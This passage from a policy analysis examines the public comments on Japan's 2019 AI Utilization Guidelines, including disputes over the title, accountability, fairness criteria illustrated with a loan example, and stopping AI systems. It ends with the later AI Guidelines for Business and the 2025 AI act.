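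| JEITA, the electronics industry association | 35 | Worked cases, clearer definitions, a named person responsible |
| Japanese Bankers Association | 6 | Criteria for fairness and for human intervention |
| Fujitsu | 3 | A new title or subtitle, worked cases |
| LINE, a messaging company | 2 | A more prominent definition of accountability |
| NTT Data | 1 | A forum for sharing cases |
| A committee preparing an association of registered information security specialists | 1 | A role for these specialists |

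The individuals sent another 73 comments, 47 of them proofreading notes from one person. Fujitsu and NTT Data also had executives on the Conference, so they were commenting on a text they had already been able to shape.

The Conference condensed the comments into 67 numbered items and answered each one:

- 20 led to a promised amendment
- 42 met with a refusal, a deferral or an explanation of the existing text
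- 5 were only noted

The share of promised amendments is slightly higher than in 2018. Seven of the 20 are editorial corrections, cross-references or entries in a table comparing AI guidelines, and two concern the Report's list of future tasks. The other 11 affect the substance or title of the Guidelines and their annex, and six of those are about fairness.

### Guideline or reference?

Keidanren objected to the word "guideline". It argued that some Japanese guidelines work as standards in practice, even without legal force, so firms that misread the title might hold back from using AI or spend money "complying" with a text that nobody has to follow. Keidanren said several members of the Conference had voiced similar worries about small businesses, national research agencies and national universities.

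Keidanren proposed calling the document a reference for establishing AI utilization guidelines. It wrote that if the Conference insisted on the existing title, Keidanren would have to conclude that the Conference did not really mean the text to be non-binding. Keidanren also warned that business could not support the report unless the Conference dealt properly with its comments. The Conference left both the accusation and the warning out of its condensed version of the submission.

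Fujitsu wanted a similar change but suggested, as an alternative, keeping "guideline" and explaining the document's role in a subtitle. The Conference took up this idea, and the final text is still called the AI Utilization Guidelines, with the subtitle "a practical reference for using AI" (AI利活用のためのプラクティカルリファレンス).

The subtitle uses the word Keidanren wanted, but in a slightly different sense. Keidanren wanted a document that firms would consult when writing their own guidelines, whereas the subtitle describes one they can consult directly when using AI.

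The Conference also refused JEITA's request to move a footnote from the preface into the main text, a change that might have helped more. The footnote contains the clearest statement that the Guidelines are not to be applied word for word like a statute. The Conference replied that the soft-law status was self-evident, but Keidanren's and Fujitsu's worries about the title suggest that it was not.

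### A minimum set of principles

Keidanren also complained that the draft did not explicitly explain FAT, the international shorthand for fairness, accountability and transparency. It argued that a firm that ignores racial or gender bias in its AI risks harm to its reputation and enormous damages. It therefore asked that the Guidelines describe following FAT as close to mandatory for certain uses.

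These positions are compatible if business wanted predictability. Keidanren feared that firms would read a flat list of ten principles as ten requirements. It wanted the Conference to separate the points that every user of AI should observe from those that are only advisable in particular fields. Firms would find it easier to plan around a few near-obligations than around many expectations of uncertain weight.

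The Conference replied that the Report's section on future developments already mentioned the international importance of fairness, accountability and transparency (FAT), and that the Conference would need to share concrete cases before deciding what applies when. The main text of the final Guidelines does not single out these three principles or describe any of the ten as near-mandatory.

Other commenters also wanted to know how to apply the rule that lets users select the relevant principles:

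- JEITA asked for guidance by industry on the minimum a firm should do, and for a growing public collection of examples.
- Fujitsu asked for cases showing which principles matter for which use.
- NTT Data suggested using the assessment list that the European Commission's expert group had published that April.
- One individual found the annex too abstract for the general public, and asked for examples from hiring, lending, targeted advertising and chatbots.

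The Conference agreed with nearly all of these suggestions but acted on few of them. Fifteen of the 67 replies refer to the same section on future developments, usually adding that examples are necessary and that sharing cases is desirable.

Waiting had some merit, because a minimum set written without evidence might have been wrong for many fields. But the Conference had collected cases in 2018, and the draft Report already used five examples, including loan screening and the self-driving taxi, to show who counts as which kind of user. The Conference could have said which principles mattered most in each of those five.

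The Conference also deferred the bankers' request for concrete criteria on when a human should review an AI's judgment. The bankers had suggested two: whether the judgment could cause someone a financial loss, and whether it affects the acceptance of an application. Either would probably have covered a refused loan. Because of the delay, each bank still had to decide for itself whether a loan officer should review refusals.

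### What accountability includes

A footnote in the draft defined accountability to include compensation as well as explanation. Three commenters wanted changes, each in a different direction.

LINE supported the broader meaning but thought readers would miss it. It quoted a Japanese dictionary that defines the word as a responsibility to explain, and asked the Conference to put the broader definition in the main text. The Conference agreed about the meaning but left the definition in a footnote.

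JEITA wanted the definition to require that one can clearly identify the person responsible, which it described as one of three key elements of accountability abroad. The Conference accepted this. Under the final definition, accountability means being able to take measures such as the following, so that the people affected by a judgment can accept it:

1. make clear who is responsible
2. explain the legitimate meaning of the judgment and the reasons for it
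3. pay compensation where necessary

The first item is a real gain, since a rejected loan applicant can do little with a right to an explanation if nobody at the bank has to give it. But it is unclear whether the bank has to tell the applicant who is responsible for giving it. The Guidelines use a verb meaning "make clear" (明確にする), a requirement the bank could meet with an internal memo, while the official overview published the same day uses one closer to "state openly" (明示する).

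The Conference also made a small change that nobody had requested. It replaced "taking" these measures with "being able to take" them, judging by the July draft of the Report, which shows the old and new wording together. A firm might therefore count as accountable because it has a complaints procedure, even if it rarely pays anyone.

The third commenter, an individual, wanted to delete compensation from the text altogether. This person argued that liability normally comes from statutes and their interpretation, and that firms may accept more by contract, but a guideline should not interfere. The commenter cited the principle of statutory reservation (法律の留保), under which the administration needs a statutory basis for certain acts, especially those that restrict people's rights or impose duties on them.

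The comment was about the footnote defining accountability, but the Conference filed it under the safety and security principles and replied that the annex mentions compensation there only as an example of what to do after harm occurs. This may be a fair defence of the annex, but it does not address the definition, which still includes compensation.

The Conference could have given a better reply by pointing out that statutory reservation limits what the state may impose, and that a voluntary text imposes nothing. It could also have explained that "where necessary" means "where the law requires it", in which case the footnote would add no liability. It did neither, so a bank cannot tell whether, under the Guidelines, it should compensate a wrongly rejected applicant when the law does not require it. If Keidanren was right that guidelines can become standards, the individual's worry had some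 merit.

JEITA also asked the Conference to address the principle only to AI service providers and business users again. The Conference refused because it thought consumers should also be accountable as far as their knowledge and abilities allow, and the secretariat's summary confirms that it kept the draft wording.

### When is a lending decision fair?

The draft's note on fairness did not specify the various criteria, so the Japanese Bankers Association asked what a firm should look at and when it could consider its AI fair. JEITA and one of the individual commenters made similar requests.

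The individual also found the annex's explanation of two criteria, demographic parity and equal opportunity, too difficult. Both compare how an AI system treats different groups:

- **Demographic parity** holds if the system approves the same share of applicants in each group.
- **Equal opportunity** holds if it approves the same share of the *qualified* applicants in each group. For a loan, these are the people who would repay.

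Suppose that a bank receives 100 applications from each of two groups, and that its AI approves only people who would repay:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 80 | 40 |
| Approved | 60 | 30 |
| Share of all applicants approved | 60% | 30% |
| Share of those who would repay approved | 75% | 75% |

The bank meets equal opportunity, because people who would repay have a 75% chance of a loan in either group. It fails demographic parity, because it approves group A twice as often as group B. It could meet both criteria by approving 30 more people from group B, but all 30 would have to be people who will default, or the approval rate among those who would repay would rise above 75% in that group. If it instead approved 45 people from each group, it would meet demographic parity, but at most 45 of the 80 good borrowers in group A, or about 56%, would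 get a loan. To meet equal opportunity as well, the bank would have to turn away good borrowers in group B and lend to people who will default.

So a bank that wants to be fair has to choose, and the choice depends partly on why fewer people in group B would repay. If the reason is past discrimination, equal opportunity may preserve its effects. Equal opportunity is also harder to check, because the bank never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

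The bankers had asked how to recognise when AI judgments unfairly discriminate against individuals. The Conference's reply was close to circular. It agreed that there are various criteria and said the Guidelines intend that AI judgments should not unfairly discriminate against individuals. More usefully, it promised to list sample criteria in the annex and to illustrate the two difficult ones with concrete examples. It deferred the bankers' further request for a benchmark on how far to even out a system's error rates.

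The individual had also complained that the annex took a position resembling affirmative action without explaining the background. The Conference's condensed version omits this complaint. A related complaint was about an annex example on credit screening and the income gap between men and women. The commenter assumed that lenders may still consider income, and thought it wrong to expect AI providers to correct the pay gap. The Conference promised a different example, which removed the confusion, but a real lender would still face the question.

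The bankers also asked whether adding a human makes a decision fair, since human judgment can also be unfair, and whether the human's reasoning should be disclosed. JEITA and the individual added that a reviewer who doesn't know what fairness means would be of little help. The Conference answered only that the need for a human depends on the field and the use. The final Guidelines still include human judgment as an expected safeguard for fairness, but do not specify what the human should know.

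Several commenters found the word "bias" ambiguous, and the Conference added a footnote defining it to include statistical, cognitive and emotional bias. This is honest but not very helpful, because a skewed sample and a prejudiced loan officer need different remedies.

Two improvements to the fairness guidance were not among the promised amendments. The principle now covers unfair discrimination against "individuals and groups". The July draft of the Report and the replies mention only individuals, so the Conference probably added groups at the last moment. A footnote also now names group fairness, which compares groups, as in the loan example, and individual fairness, which usually means treating similar people alike.

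The other improvement is in the table that matches points to phases of use. Businesses should now watch for biased data and algorithms through to the operation phase, so a bank whose model changes after launch should keep checking it. JEITA had asked the Conference to look for gaps in this table, but the official reply postponed the matter.

### Stopping a system, and other promises

JEITA pointed out that two of the OECD's principles apply throughout an AI system's life cycle, and that the OECD counts retiring a system as part of operating it. The draft's phases of use ended with operation and did not mention stopping. The Conference promised to fix this, and in the final text, people who operate AI should monitor it, and both they and people who only use AI should stop it if necessary.

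The addition is a few words long and does not distinguish an emergency stop from permanent retirement or specify who should decide. JEITA had separately proposed that people on the spot should be able to halt a dangerous system, as with the emergency button on a machine tool, and the Conference replied that the annex already covered this. One individual doubted that a simple off switch would work for networked ships, trains, aircraft and cars. That comment is missing from the 67 items, although it matters for the self-driving taxi, which may need to pull over safely before it shuts down.

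JEITA got less than it wanted from another promise. It had proposed that consumers should avoid feeding lies or harmful material to an AI service that they know learns from them. Under the final text, consumers should pay attention to the content of data, including whether it is wrong or malicious, only if they collect the data and train the AI themselves, so someone who teaches a public chatbot to insult people is not covered.

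The Conference's most important refusal outside the main disputes concerned the definition of AI, which still requires software that can change through use. JEITA asked about a trained model that is built into hardware and never changes afterwards, which seemed to fall outside the definition, and an individual raised a similar doubt. The Conference left JEITA's example out of its summary and replied that its definition did not differ much from the OECD's. It added that English speakers had understood the definition since the translation came out two years earlier.

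This does not answer the question. The OECD's 2019 definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by humans, whether or not they keep learning. Under the Japanese definition, a bank could argue that the Guidelines do not apply to a screening model it trained once and froze, even though such a model can discriminate as badly as one that keeps learning. The Guidelines give machine learning software as an example of AI, so most readers would probably include the frozen model, but the wording is ambiguous.

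### From the 2019 Guidelines to the AI Guidelines for Business

In April 2024, MIC and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) merged the AI Utilization Guidelines, the 2017 draft for developers and METI's guidelines on AI governance into the *AI Guidelines for Business*. This voluntary text is for firms and other organisations that develop, provide or use AI. Unlike the 2019 text, it does not cover consumers or data providers.

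Some of the 2019 requests reappear in the new document. Its accountability section includes designating a responsible person, as JEITA had wanted, and its annex contains a checklist and worksheets for applying the guidance. The ministries published version 1.1 in March 2025.

In May 2025 the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed an act to promote the development and use of AI, which came fully into force that September. Under the act, businesses must cooperate with government policy on AI, but there are no penalties. The government can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then give firms guidance and advice. It must also draw up a national AI plan. The cabinet adopted the first in December 2025, and a further draft was open for comment in June 2026.

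Japan therefore now has a general statute on AI, but not one with the clear conditions and definite penalties that some commenters wanted in 2018. For a bank deciding how to screen loans, the detailed AI guidance is still voluntary, and binding duties come mainly from other laws, such as those on personal information.
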